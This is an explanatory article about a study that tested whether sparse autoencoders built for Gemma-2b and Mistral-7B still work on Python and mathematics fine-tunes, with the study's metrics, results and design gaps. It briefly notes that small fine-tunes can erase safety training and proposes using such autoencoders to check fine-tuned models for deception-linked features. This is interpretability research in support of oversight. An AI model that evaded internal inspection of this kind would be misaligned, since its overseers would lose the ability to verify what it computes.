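# How Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea tested whether sparse autoencoders transfer to fine-tuned models

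## What was the experiment meant to find out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to see what the model is computing. The model's internal activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions match something a person can name, such as flattery. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into procedures people can follow.

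Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one model, but most models go through further training before anyone uses them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Taras Kutsyk, Tommaso Mencattini and Ciprian Florea (2024) asked whether an SAE still works after this further training. They took SAEs that others had trained on two general-purpose models, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B, and applied them unchanged to a version of Gemma specialised in Python code and a version of Mistral specialised in mathematics. The SAE for Mistral still worked on the specialised version, but the one for Gemma did not.

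### What a sparse autoencoder does

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Individual neurons are hard to interpret. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention one that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text.

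Researchers train SAEs to undo this overlap. Write $x$ for the activation vector of one token. The SAE's first half, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

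Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which that direction is active on this token. A direction together with its strength is a feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and the directions $d_i$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises every active feature, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Shu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the network could copy its input without separating anything meaningful. If $\alpha$ is too high, the reconstruction loses information, and if it is too low, too many features are active at once for anyone to interpret them. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea describe SAEs with this penalty, and *Follow the Features* (2026), a paper on choosing data for instruction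 training, still defines them by the same loss. Some newer designs differ, such as the one in *Gemma Scope* (2024), where Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features directly.

A toy case with two coordinates and three features shows the arithmetic. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the activation vector be $x = (2.2, 1.6)$. Suppose the encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction in turn, which gives 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, and then adds the offsets −1.2, −1.7 and −0.6. The results are 1.0, −0.1 and 2.0, and ReLU turns the −0.1 into zero. With a decoder offset of zero, the decoder returns

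$$1.0 \times (1, 0) + 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6),$$

which is an exact copy built from two features out of three. A sum of 2.2 times $d_1$ and 1.6 times $d_2$ would also have been exact. But its strengths add up to 3.8 instead of 3.0, so it costs more under the penalty. The penalty also has a side effect. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the exact copy has a loss of 0.300, and lowering both strengths by 0.03 brings the loss down to about 0.297, at the price of a slightly wrong vector. A trained SAE is therefore a little off even on the model it was made for, and any test on another model has to start from that baseline.

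Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and it changes the model's weights. The same token then produces a different activation vector, while the SAE stays the same. Suppose fine-tuning doubled the toy vector to $(4.4, 3.2)$. The encoder would now give 3.2, 1.5 and 4.6, so all three features would be active, and the decoder would return $(5.96, 5.18)$, which is far from $(4.4, 3.2)$. The reconstruction goes wrong even though the vector's direction hasn't changed, because the SAE's training fitted the offsets to vectors of the old length. Real SAEs have thousands of features and may break in other ways, but the example shows why reuse has to be tested. Here, an SAE transfers if it was trained on the base model (the model after its first, general training) and still works on the fine-tuned model without retraining.

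### Why anyone would want to reuse one

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 of them, enough to cover every layer and sublayer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. This took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A single SAE takes far less compute than a complete suite, but anyone who wanted a new one for each version of a model would have to repeat the training every time. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, and they save compute by training SAEs on a small model and mapping them onto a larger one.

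Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea point out that pretraining a competitive model takes so much compute that only a few such models exist, so interpretability researchers could hope to train SAEs for all of them. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, and fine-tuned models are far more numerous. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had by then reached a million models, including many fine-tuned versions of the leading ones. If a modest fine-tune makes an SAE useless, SAEs for the few base models would be of little help in understanding the models people actually run.

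Earlier studies had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can erase a model's alignment, meaning here the safe behaviour that developers instil through training. This led Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea to ask, "Is the interpretability of a model as weak as alignment to finetuning?" If the answer were no, they argue, safety might come to depend more on inspecting models' internals and less on training them to behave.

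The comparison between SAEs and safeguards under fine-tuning is a loose one. An SAE that survives fine-tuning does not keep the model safe, but it usefully lets people continue to examine the model's internals after the safe behaviour has gone. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea also did not measure whether their Python and mathematics fine-tunes had weakened any safeguards, so their results bear only on whether SAEs survive fine-tuning.

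Ideally, researchers could trace how features feed into one another in a base model, check that no feature linked to deception takes part in certain computations, and then repeat the analysis with the same SAE on every fine-tuned descendant. Kutsyk and colleagues call this the most ambitious meaning of transfer and put it out of scope, partly because no standard method for such an analysis existed. They tested whether the SAE still rebuilds the activations and whether its features are still active in the same places, both of which would have to be true for the larger analysis to work.

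### Where the work came from

The post was a project submission for AI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by BlueDot Impact. The LessWrong forum's index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* dates it to 29 September 2024. According to Mencattini's notice *Sae Transfer Neurips*, the authors later presented a paper version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024. The workshop, *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (UniReps), met in Vancouver on 14 December and was about when, how and why different neural models learn the same representations. The published volume, *Proceedings of UniReps*, does not include the paper.

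The experiment began in a course, which explains much of its design. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea say they trained no SAEs of their own because they had little time.

### The study it extends

Two months earlier, on 18 July 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda had published *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. The two groups were connected, at least later. Kutsyk's forum profile describes him as a master's student at the University of L'Aquila and a scholar in the winter 2024 cohort that Nanda and Conmy mentored at MATS, a research training programme.

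Kissane and colleagues studied pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the chat model its developers had fine-tuned from it to follow instructions. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, using the same middle layer of the residual stream and the same general text collection, the Pile. They then tested each SAE on the other model. They did this for Mistral-7B, the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and Gemma 2B, which was the exception to their finding that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models.

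The later experiment uses their measures throughout. The clean loss is the model's ordinary cross-entropy error in predicting the next token. The reconstruction loss is the same error measured after the researchers replace the original activations with the SAE's output. With a good SAE, it is only slightly higher than the clean loss. L0 is the average number of features active per token. Variance explained measures how closely the SAE's output matches the original activations, and 100% would be a perfect copy. The results below are for the four combinations in the Mistral pair, excluding a small share of unusually large activations.

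| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Clean loss | Reconstruction loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |

The last two rows matter most for reuse. Inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat model, the base SAE gave a reconstruction loss of 1.80, against 1.78 for the SAE trained on that model. Converting the losses to probabilities shows that the model typically gave the correct next token about an 18.3% chance when it ran normally, 16.9% with its own SAE in place and 16.5% with the base SAE. Most of the drop therefore comes from inserting any SAE, and using the base SAE instead of the model's own adds very little to it.

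The base SAE did worse in the other two columns. It needed 126 features per token, compared with 101 for the chat SAE, and explained 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2%. Its description of the activations was therefore longer and less accurate, though most of what it missed evidently had little effect on predicting the next token. How well an SAE transfers therefore depends on the measure used. It also depends on the direction of the swap, since the chat SAE did clearly worse on the base model (1.79 against 1.63) than the base SAE did on the chat model.

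Kissane and colleagues also tested the SAEs on answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote to about 50 instructions, since chat models are meant to respond to instructions. Both SAEs did worse on these answers than on general text. The clean loss was 0.16, and the reconstruction loss rose to 0.49 with the base SAE and 0.46 with the chat SAE, so the gap between the two SAEs stayed small.

Kissane and colleagues then tried to repair the base SAE, which explained only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model when the unusually large activations were put back in. They trained it further on 5 million tokens' worth of chat-model activations, about 0.6% of the 800 million tokens used to train the chat SAE from scratch. Variance explained rose to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of the SAE trained from scratch, and L0 fell from 170 to 86. They did not check whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret.

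Kissane and colleagues repaired only their Mistral and Qwen SAEs, which had mostly transferred already and broke down on a small fraction of activations. They did not try the repair on Gemma, the one pair where transfer failed outright. Their result therefore only partly supports Kutsyk and colleagues, who cite it as a sign that SAEs which fail to transfer can be repaired with little compute.

The reason the Mistral SAE transferred at all is also disputed. Kissane and colleagues took their results to mean that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues later proposed instead that the feature space stays relevant after fine-tuning, even though the model comes to use it differently. The disagreement matters for Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea's experiment because they hoped to predict transfer from the similarity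 of the activations alone.

### What the new experiment changed

Chat training teaches a model to converse and follow instructions on any subject. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea studied models with narrower training, for Python and for mathematics, which is closer to what many people want from fine-tuning. They used ready-made SAEs from SAELens, a public software library, which limited the base models and layers they could study. They tested what they call transfer "by default", without retraining the SAEs either from scratch or as a repair.

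This meant the experiment needed few resources, but it also lacked a useful comparison. Kissane and colleagues could compare the base SAE's 1.80 with the 1.78 of an SAE made for the chat model, and so tell how much of the error came from the swap. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea had no SAE made for either fine-tuned model, so they compared each SAE's performance on the fine-tuned model with its performance on its own base model. That comparison doesn't show how well an SAE made for the fine-tuned model would have done.

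Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea first compared the residual-stream vectors of the base and fine-tuned models on the same tokens, expecting an SAE to transfer better where the vectors were more alike. They then ran each SAE on both models and measured how sparse its features were and how well it reconstructed the activations. Finally, they checked whether individual features were active on the same tokens in both models and made the same next tokens more likely.

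## Which models, layers and autoencoders were used, and what did the choice leave uncontrolled?

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea could only use models that had ready-made SAEs. Within that limit, they looked for fine-tuned models of a kind that many people would use, and chose two pairs, each made up of a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. They used Google's Gemma-2b and a Python model that Dishank Shah had published on Hugging Face for code, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B (version 0.1) and MetaMath-Mistral-7B for mathematics. Joseph Bloom, a developer of SAELens, had trained the SAE for Gemma, and the one for Mistral came from Josh Engels.

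| | Gemma pair | Mistral pair |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2b, 2.5 billion parameters, 18 layers | Mistral-7B v0.1, about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers |
| Fine-tuned model | Gemma-2b-it-finetuned-python-codes | MetaMath-Mistral-7B |
| Training after the base model | Instructions, then Python | Mathematics |
| SAE release | gemma-2b-res-jb | mistral-7b-res-wg |
| Position of the SAE | Residual stream, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
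| Relative depth (calculated) | 39% | about 25% |
| Features | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Features per dimension of the residual stream | 8 | 16 (calculated) |
| Text used to train the SAE | FineWeb | The Pile and Alpaca |

Layer numbers start from zero, so the Gemma SAE reads the residual stream after seven of the model's 18 layers.

### The two fine-tuned models

Kutsyk and colleagues mistakenly credit the mathematics model to Meta, as the name *MetaMath-Mistral-7B* might suggest. Yu, Jiang and colleagues, who wrote *MetaMath* (2023), were from Cambridge, two Chinese universities (SUSTech and HKUST), Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the Alan Turing Institute and the Max Planck Society. They made new training questions from the training sets of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. According to its model card, the Mistral model trained on these questions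 solved 77.7% of GSM8K's test problems, while a Llama 2 model of the same size with the same extra training solved 66.5%.

Much less is known about the Python model. In *GifPC-2b*, Shah names his dataset, python-codes-25k, which pairs instructions with Python code that carries them out, but he gives no test scores and does not describe the training procedure.

That omission bears on Kutsyk and colleagues' claim that both models are full fine-tunes, meaning that training left no layer frozen. The residual stream at a given layer depends only on the input and the layers up to that point. If a developer froze those layers and trained only the later ones, the vectors reaching the SAE would be the same in both models. The SAE would then transfer perfectly however much the later layers had changed, so the test would be uninformative.

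The SAE did transfer to the Mistral model, which its developers "fully fine-tuned", according to the model card. They also advise a learning rate of a fifth to a tenth of the one they used for Llama 2. A low learning rate tends to keep the weights close to where they started, so the good result for Mistral may reflect gentle training as well as the subject matter, but nobody has separated the two effects.

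The SAE failed on Gemma, so trivial transfer is not a concern there. The missing training procedure still matters because Shah started from Gemma-2b-it, the version of Gemma-2b that Google had already trained to follow instructions. If he froze the early layers or trained only briefly, the vectors at layer 6 would be identical or nearly identical to those of Gemma-2b-it. The experiment would then have tested Google's instruction training, with little or no effect from the Python training.

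### The quality of the two autoencoders

Bloom described his Gemma SAEs as a "quick and dirty" release to unblock other researchers. In the release card, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, he says the three SAEs, for layers 0, 6 and 12, are probably under-trained. At layer 6 he raised the learning rate tenfold to see whether training would go faster. The number of active features per token fell sooner, but many more features died, meaning they never activated on the sampled text. Bloom thought this had probably made the reconstruction worse. He estimated that up to 7,000 features were dead, which would be 43% of the total. At layer 12, where he used a different set-up, fewer than 200 were dead.

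The layer 6 SAE was noticeably inaccurate even on the model it was made for. By Bloom's figures, inserting it raised Gemma-2b's next-token loss from 2.647 to 3.103, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 7.1% to 4.5%. Bloom's loss-recovered score of 95.33% makes the SAE look much better because its zero point is a model whose activations at this layer are all set to zero, which can predict almost nothing. Kissane and colleagues, who used the same kind of score, call this baseline very unrealistic.

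Engels left no such notes with his upload, *Mistral-7B-Residual-Stream-SAEs*, which contains SAEs for layers 8, 16 and 24 and a 24-byte readme file. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), a paper he wrote with colleagues, gives a fuller account. It describes Mistral SAEs at the same three layers and with the same number of features, 65,536. He and his colleagues trained these on more than a billion tokens from a subset of the Pile and from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. They reset dead features during training, but around 1,000 dead features remained, about 1.5% of the 65,536.

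Dead features could make an SAE more fragile. A feature that never activates on the base model adds nothing to the output there, so training hasn't corrected how it behaves on other inputs. When fine-tuning shifts the activation vectors, the feature may activate and add an unwanted direction to the output. The Gemma SAE had far more dead features, and most of them did activate in the Python model, though only weakly.

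Engels and colleagues also normalised the size of the activation vectors before training their SAE, while Bloom, at layer 6, did not. In the toy example earlier, doubling the length of a vector spoiled its reconstruction. Rescaling every vector to a fixed length first would prevent this, but multiplying all vectors by the same constant would not, because the doubled vector would still be twice as long. Kutsyk and colleagues do not discuss normalisation, so its effect on their result is unknown.

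Bloom's hastily trained SAE may have worsened the Gemma failure, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause. Kissane and colleagues had trained their own SAE on Gemma-2b, at layer 9 and with twice as many features, and it also failed on Gemma-2b-it.

### The comparison that is missing

The two pairs differ in model family and size, the SAE's relative depth, width, training text and quality, the subject of the fine-tuning, and the number of training stages. With only one success and one failure, any of these differences could in principle explain the contrast. In particular, the design cannot show that Python training disturbs a model's activations more than mathematics training does.

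Other studies make some of the differences, including depth, look less important. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained matching SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Inside the instruction-tuned model, the base SAEs had nearly the same effect as the SAEs trained on that model at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at the deepest layer. This evidence is indirect because Dream works differently from Gemma and Mistral. But both SAEs in the present experiment sit in the first 40% of their models, and Kissane and colleagues found the same split between Mistral and Gemma at the middle layer of each.

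The number of training stages is a much more serious problem. Bloom trained his SAE on Gemma-2b. Two rounds of training separate that model from Shah's, first Google's instruction training and then the Python training, so either could be responsible when the SAE fails on Shah's model. Only one round separates the two Mistral models.

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea could have helped separate the effects of instruction tuning and Python training by running the same SAE on Gemma-2b-it with the same tokens. Gemma-2b-it was already public, and the test required no new SAE. If the SAE had failed there about as badly as it did on Shah's Python model, the Python training would have added little to the damage. If it had worked there, the Python training would have been the cause of the failure on Shah's model.

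Kissane and colleagues had already run a similar test. When they inserted their own SAE, trained on the base model Gemma-2b, the loss of Gemma-2b-it on general text rose from 3.13 to 10.12. With an SAE trained on Gemma-2b-it itself, it rose only to 3.19. They attributed the failure to the weights, which differ between Gemma-2b and Gemma-2b-it far more than is usual for a model and its fine-tuned version. Google's instruction training was therefore probably enough to make Bloom's SAE fail too. If so, the Gemma result mostly repeats a known problem with one pair of models and is weak evidence about narrow fine-tuning.

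Kutsyk and colleagues mention the extra stage when they introduce the models, and later write that the failure "should come as no surprise" after the earlier study. But they do not list the extra stage among their limitations, and their conclusion presents the Python and mathematics models as two outcomes of fine-tuning.

A commenter on the post who had worked at Google guessed that Google may have produced Gemma-2b by distillation (training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one), which could explain why the Gemma models differ so much. The commenter suggested that Gemma-2b and the Python model might have been distilled separately from two similar but not identical larger models. The commenter attributed the partial similarity between their activations to a shared starting model, or at least shared token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). For Mistral,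 the commenter expected ordinary fine-tuning without distillation, and so was not surprised that the SAE transferred.

The guess cannot be quite right as stated because, as Kutsyk pointed out in his reply, Shah made the Python model by fine-tuning Gemma-2b-it. Kutsyk added that Shah had probably used few training updates, and that he expected the same large difference to exist already between Gemma-2b and Gemma-2b-it. Applied to that earlier step, the conjecture would fit the unusual weights that Kissane and colleagues found, but neither side had evidence about how Google trained the models. The reply also weakens the experiment, because the fewer updates Shah made, the less the difference between the paired Gemma models has to do with Python.

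### The text used for testing

Kutsyk and colleagues used a sample of 256,000 tokens for nearly all their measurements. They were able to run the same tokens through the base and fine-tuned models because the vocabularies in each pair differed only by one padding token. The samples came from each SAE's original training data. For Gemma this was FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, according to *6-RES-JB*, the SAE's page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE features. The base model's loss on the sample, 2.65, also agrees with the 2.647 on Bloom's card. For Mistral it was the mixture of the Pile and Alpaca, according to Engels and colleagues' description.

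Keeping the text fixed means that if an SAE does worse on the fine-tuned model, the changed weights must be the cause. It also tests each SAE on the kind of text it was trained on, where it should perform best.

A drawback of testing on general text is that people use a model fine-tuned on Python to work with Python. FineWeb is mostly ordinary prose, and the Pile includes code and mathematics only as part of a broad mix. Fine-tuning on mathematics might change a model's activations most when it solves a mathematics problem and hardly at all when it processes a news article. If so, the Mistral result could look better than it would in practice. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea acknowledge this and call for tests on the kinds of text that fine-tuned models are used for.

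The Gemma result might be distorted in the opposite direction, because raw web pages are unfamiliar input for a model trained to answer instructions. Kissane and colleagues also tried their Gemma SAE on answers that Gemma-2b-it had written itself, and the loss rose from 0.32 to 19.45. The SAE's failure on this more natural text is some evidence against such a distortion.

The format of the text is a smaller imbalance. The recommended prompt for MetaMath-Mistral-7B follows Alpaca's template, with a line announcing an instruction and then a heading for the response. Engels and colleagues had included Alpaca in the Mistral SAE's training data, so that SAE had probably been trained on text in a similar format. Bloom's SAE was trained only on web pages, although Shah's model was trained on instructions too.

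### A design with more of the controls

In a later study, *Feature Drift*, Galichin and colleagues compared six base models with their chat versions, using two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each base model's depth. Every SAE had 65,536 features, with exactly 100 active on each token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of general text. Width, sparsity and relative depth were therefore the same across model families, unlike in the earlier experiment with Gemma and Mistral.

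They then changed the text and the model one at a time. They measured the share of variance that the SAE's output leaves unexplained, so lower is better.

- Moving from general text to chat conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points.
- Moving from the base model to the chat model, while keeping the conversations, added another 2 to 3 points.

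Changing the text did more damage here than changing the model, and Kutsyk and colleagues changed only the model. They tested chat models on general text, a condition Galichin and colleagues never ran for this measure, so the two designs do not overlap completely. Chat training also differs from training on code or mathematics. But the result is a reason to doubt that testing on general text alone shows how well an SAE will work in actual use.

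Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on the chat models to estimate the best a transferred SAE could do. The transferred SAEs left about 9 points more of the variance unexplained than these did. This gap may be an underestimate, since the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens. The Qwen models were an exception, with little loss in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models having been trained on a large amount of conversation, which would leave less for chat training to change.

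Autoencoders transferred about as well for both Gemma 2 models as for the Llama models. The poor transfer in the first Gemma is therefore not common to all Gemma models, which again points to the particular relation between Gemma-2b and Gemma-2b-it.

The study also tested whether an SAE transfers only when the base and chat models' activations are similar. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens whose base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each token, they divided the SAE's reconstruction error on the chat vector by the squared distance between the chat and base vectors. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat vector than the base vector is. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAEs had captured part of what was new in the chat model.

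Using a different selection of features, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly redeploys existing features. However, a ratio of 0.7 still leaves a large error, and some of the newly active features may reflect a poor fit rather than a real change in what the model represents. The numbers do show that an SAE can keep working on a fair share of tokens where the vectors have moved apart, so Kutsyk and colleagues' plan to predict transfer from similarity needs evidence from more than two pairs.

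The SAEs needed for a properly controlled version of the Gemma test now exist. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* provides them for every layer of the pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A researcher can fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on Python and apply both its SAE and the pretrained model's SAE to the result. The fine-tuned model is two rounds of training away from the pretrained model and one round away from the instruction-tuned model. Comparing the two SAEs on it, and also testing the pretrained model's SAE on the instruction-tuned model, would show which round of training makes the SAE less accurate.

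*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and examined the results with SAEs made for that same model, a matched starting point that the Python test lacked. The paper argues that because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its features must reflect a real change in the model's representations. The failure on Gemma-2b is a reason not to assume this, since features can also change because the SAE no longer fits the activations. A matched starting point makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Measuring the SAE's reconstruction on the fine-tuned model would show whether it still fits.

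## How well did the autoencoders rebuild the activations?

In tests by Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea, the Mistral SAE rebuilt activations less accurately on the fine-tuned model than on the base model, but this hardly affected the model's predictions. The Gemma SAE's reconstructions were further from the real activations than a constant guess would have been.

### The measures

For a sample of $T$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the average number of active features per token is

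$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \#\{\, i : f_i(x_t) > 0 \,\}$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of features that meet the condition. In a working SAE, Kutsyk and colleagues expected L0 to be below about 1% of all features.

Finding the reconstruction loss takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text up to the SAE's layer and record each token's activation vector $x_t$.
2. Pass each vector through the SAE to get its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$.
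3. Put $\hat{x}_t$ in the place of $x_t$ and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next.

The comparison uses the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The same formula gives the clean loss when the model runs normally, without steps 2 and 3. The reconstruction loss minus the clean loss is the loss delta. Since $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), a loss delta of 0.15 means that inserting the SAE multiplies this probability by $e^{-0.15}$, or 0.86.

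Variance explained is the R-squared score of the reconstructions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 0. The score has no lower limit. Suppose the activations were single numbers, 1, 2 and 3, and the SAE returned 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors would add up to 12 and the squared distances from the mean to 2, so the score would be $1 - 12/2 = -5$. Every output is too high by 2, but the differences between tokens are exactly right, so a strongly negative score doesn't mean the output is random.

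### The results

| Model | L0 | Clean loss | Reconstruction loss | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 83.37 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B (fine-tuned) | 90.22 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2b (base) | 53.59 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma Python model (fine-tuned) | 84.74 | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

Even without an SAE, both fine-tuned models had higher clean losses than their base models, meaning they were worse at predicting general text. The loss delta takes this into account. For Mistral, it was only 0.01 higher in the mathematics model than in the base model, which is about the size of the rounding in the table. Converting the losses to probabilities shows that the SAE lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 16.9% to 14.5% in the base model and from 14.4% to 12.2% in the mathematics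 model, keeping about 85% of the original probability in both.

In the Gemma Python model, the probability falls from 3.7% to 0.06% by the same calculation. The squared error was 11.27 times the error from using the mean vector instead. Bloom's SAE already kept only 60% of the original probability in the base model, and it kept 1.5% in the Python model.

Kutsyk and colleagues write that Mistral's variance explained increased a bit, but their table shows it falling from 0.68 to 0.58. The table is probably right, because they describe the reconstruction as slightly worse in the next sentence.

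The Gemma failure is hard to detect from L0. L0 rose by 58% to 84.74 active features, but that is still only 0.52% of the SAE's 16,384, well within the 1% guideline. An SAE can activate a reasonable number of features even when they are the wrong ones or have the wrong strengths. The average can also hide a lot of variation between tokens. According to Bloom's release card, L0 has a long tail of tokens with far more active features than usual.

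Variance explained is a poor way to compare the two SAEs. On the base models, the Gemma SAE explained 97% of the variance and the Mistral SAE 68%, yet the Gemma SAE raised the loss more than three times as much. This may be because a few directions account for most of the variance. If one coordinate had a variance of 97 and another a variance of 3, an SAE that reproduced only the first would explain 97% of the variance, even if the later layers relied mainly on the second. Nobody has checked whether this happens in Gemma-2b at layer 6.

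In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a regular relationship between reconstruction error and loss when they held L0 fixed and varied only the SAE's size. But SAEs of different designs gave different losses at the same reconstruction error. Bloom's and Engels's SAEs differ in much more than size, so it is safer to compare each one with its own result on the base model than to compare the two with each other.

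### Loss recovered and its unrealistic baseline

Many SAE studies also report loss recovered, which puts the reconstruction loss on a scale from 0 to 100%. Kutsyk and colleagues give only the loss delta, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the whole residual stream at that layer set to zero. The later layers of Gemma and Mistral add no constants, so the stream stays at zero through the final layer, and the model gives every token the same probability. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and Mistral's has 32,000, so the losses should be $\ln 256{,}000 = 12.45$ and $\ln 32{,}000 = 10.37$. Kissane and colleagues measured exactly these values for both pairs of models.

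By this calculation, loss recovered was 98.3% for Mistral-7B and 98.1% for the mathematics model. For Gemma, it was about 95% in the base model, close to the 95.33% on Bloom's card, and 54% in the Python model.

The 54% belongs to the SAE that left the model giving the correct token a one-in-1,800 chance, so it is less of a success than it sounds. A uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary would give that token a one-in-256,000 chance, and almost any output that preserves some information will beat that.

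Gao and colleagues criticise the baseline for this reason. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it scored 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer this compute equivalent as a measure. Converting Mistral's 98% in the same way would require knowing how the loss of Mistral models falls as training compute grows, but the GPT-4 case shows that a score this high can go with a large drop in ability.

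Bloom had given a similar warning about his earlier SAEs for GPT-2, writing in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* that the score makes SAEs on the residual stream look better than they are. The zero baseline was originally used for SAEs trained on MLPs, a type of sublayer that adds to the residual stream, and it suits residual stream SAEs much less well. Zeroing one sublayer's output leaves what the others added, whereas zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far.

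The score can also fall below zero. When Kissane and colleagues put an SAE trained on Gemma-2b-it into Gemma-2b, the loss reached 98.30, far above the 12.45 that uniform guessing would give, because the model had become confident in the wrong tokens. Bloom's SAE did less damage in the Python model.

### Leaving out the outliers

A few tokens have activation vectors with an unusually large norm (length), and an SAE from another model tends to rebuild them very badly. Kissane and colleagues found that in Gemma-2b these were all beginning-of-sequence tokens, which mark the start of a text. In Mistral-7B, 63% were beginning-of-sequence tokens, 26% were the first newline in a text, and the rest were paragraph symbols. Later tokens can draw on these positions through attention, so rebuilding one of them badly can spoil predictions throughout the text.

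Like Kissane and colleagues, Kutsyk and colleagues therefore filtered out activations above a certain norm, 290 for Gemma and 200 for Mistral. This removed 0.24% of the Gemma activations and 0.7% of the Mistral ones, or roughly 600 and 1,800 tokens out of 256,000. Such exclusions are common. For example, Lieberum and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text when they evaluated their SAEs.

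The thresholds are close to the 300 and 200 that Kissane and colleagues used, but they may not be comparable. Kissane and colleagues rescaled the activations so that their average norm was the square root of the vector's dimension, about 45 for Gemma and 64 for Mistral. This made their thresholds about 6.6 and 3.1 times the average norm. Kutsyk and colleagues do not say whether they also rescaled the activations. If they used raw norms, a threshold of 200 could be much stricter or looser relative to a typical token. Their Mistral filter removed nearly four times the share that Kissane and colleagues' filter did, although differences in layer and text may also have contributed.

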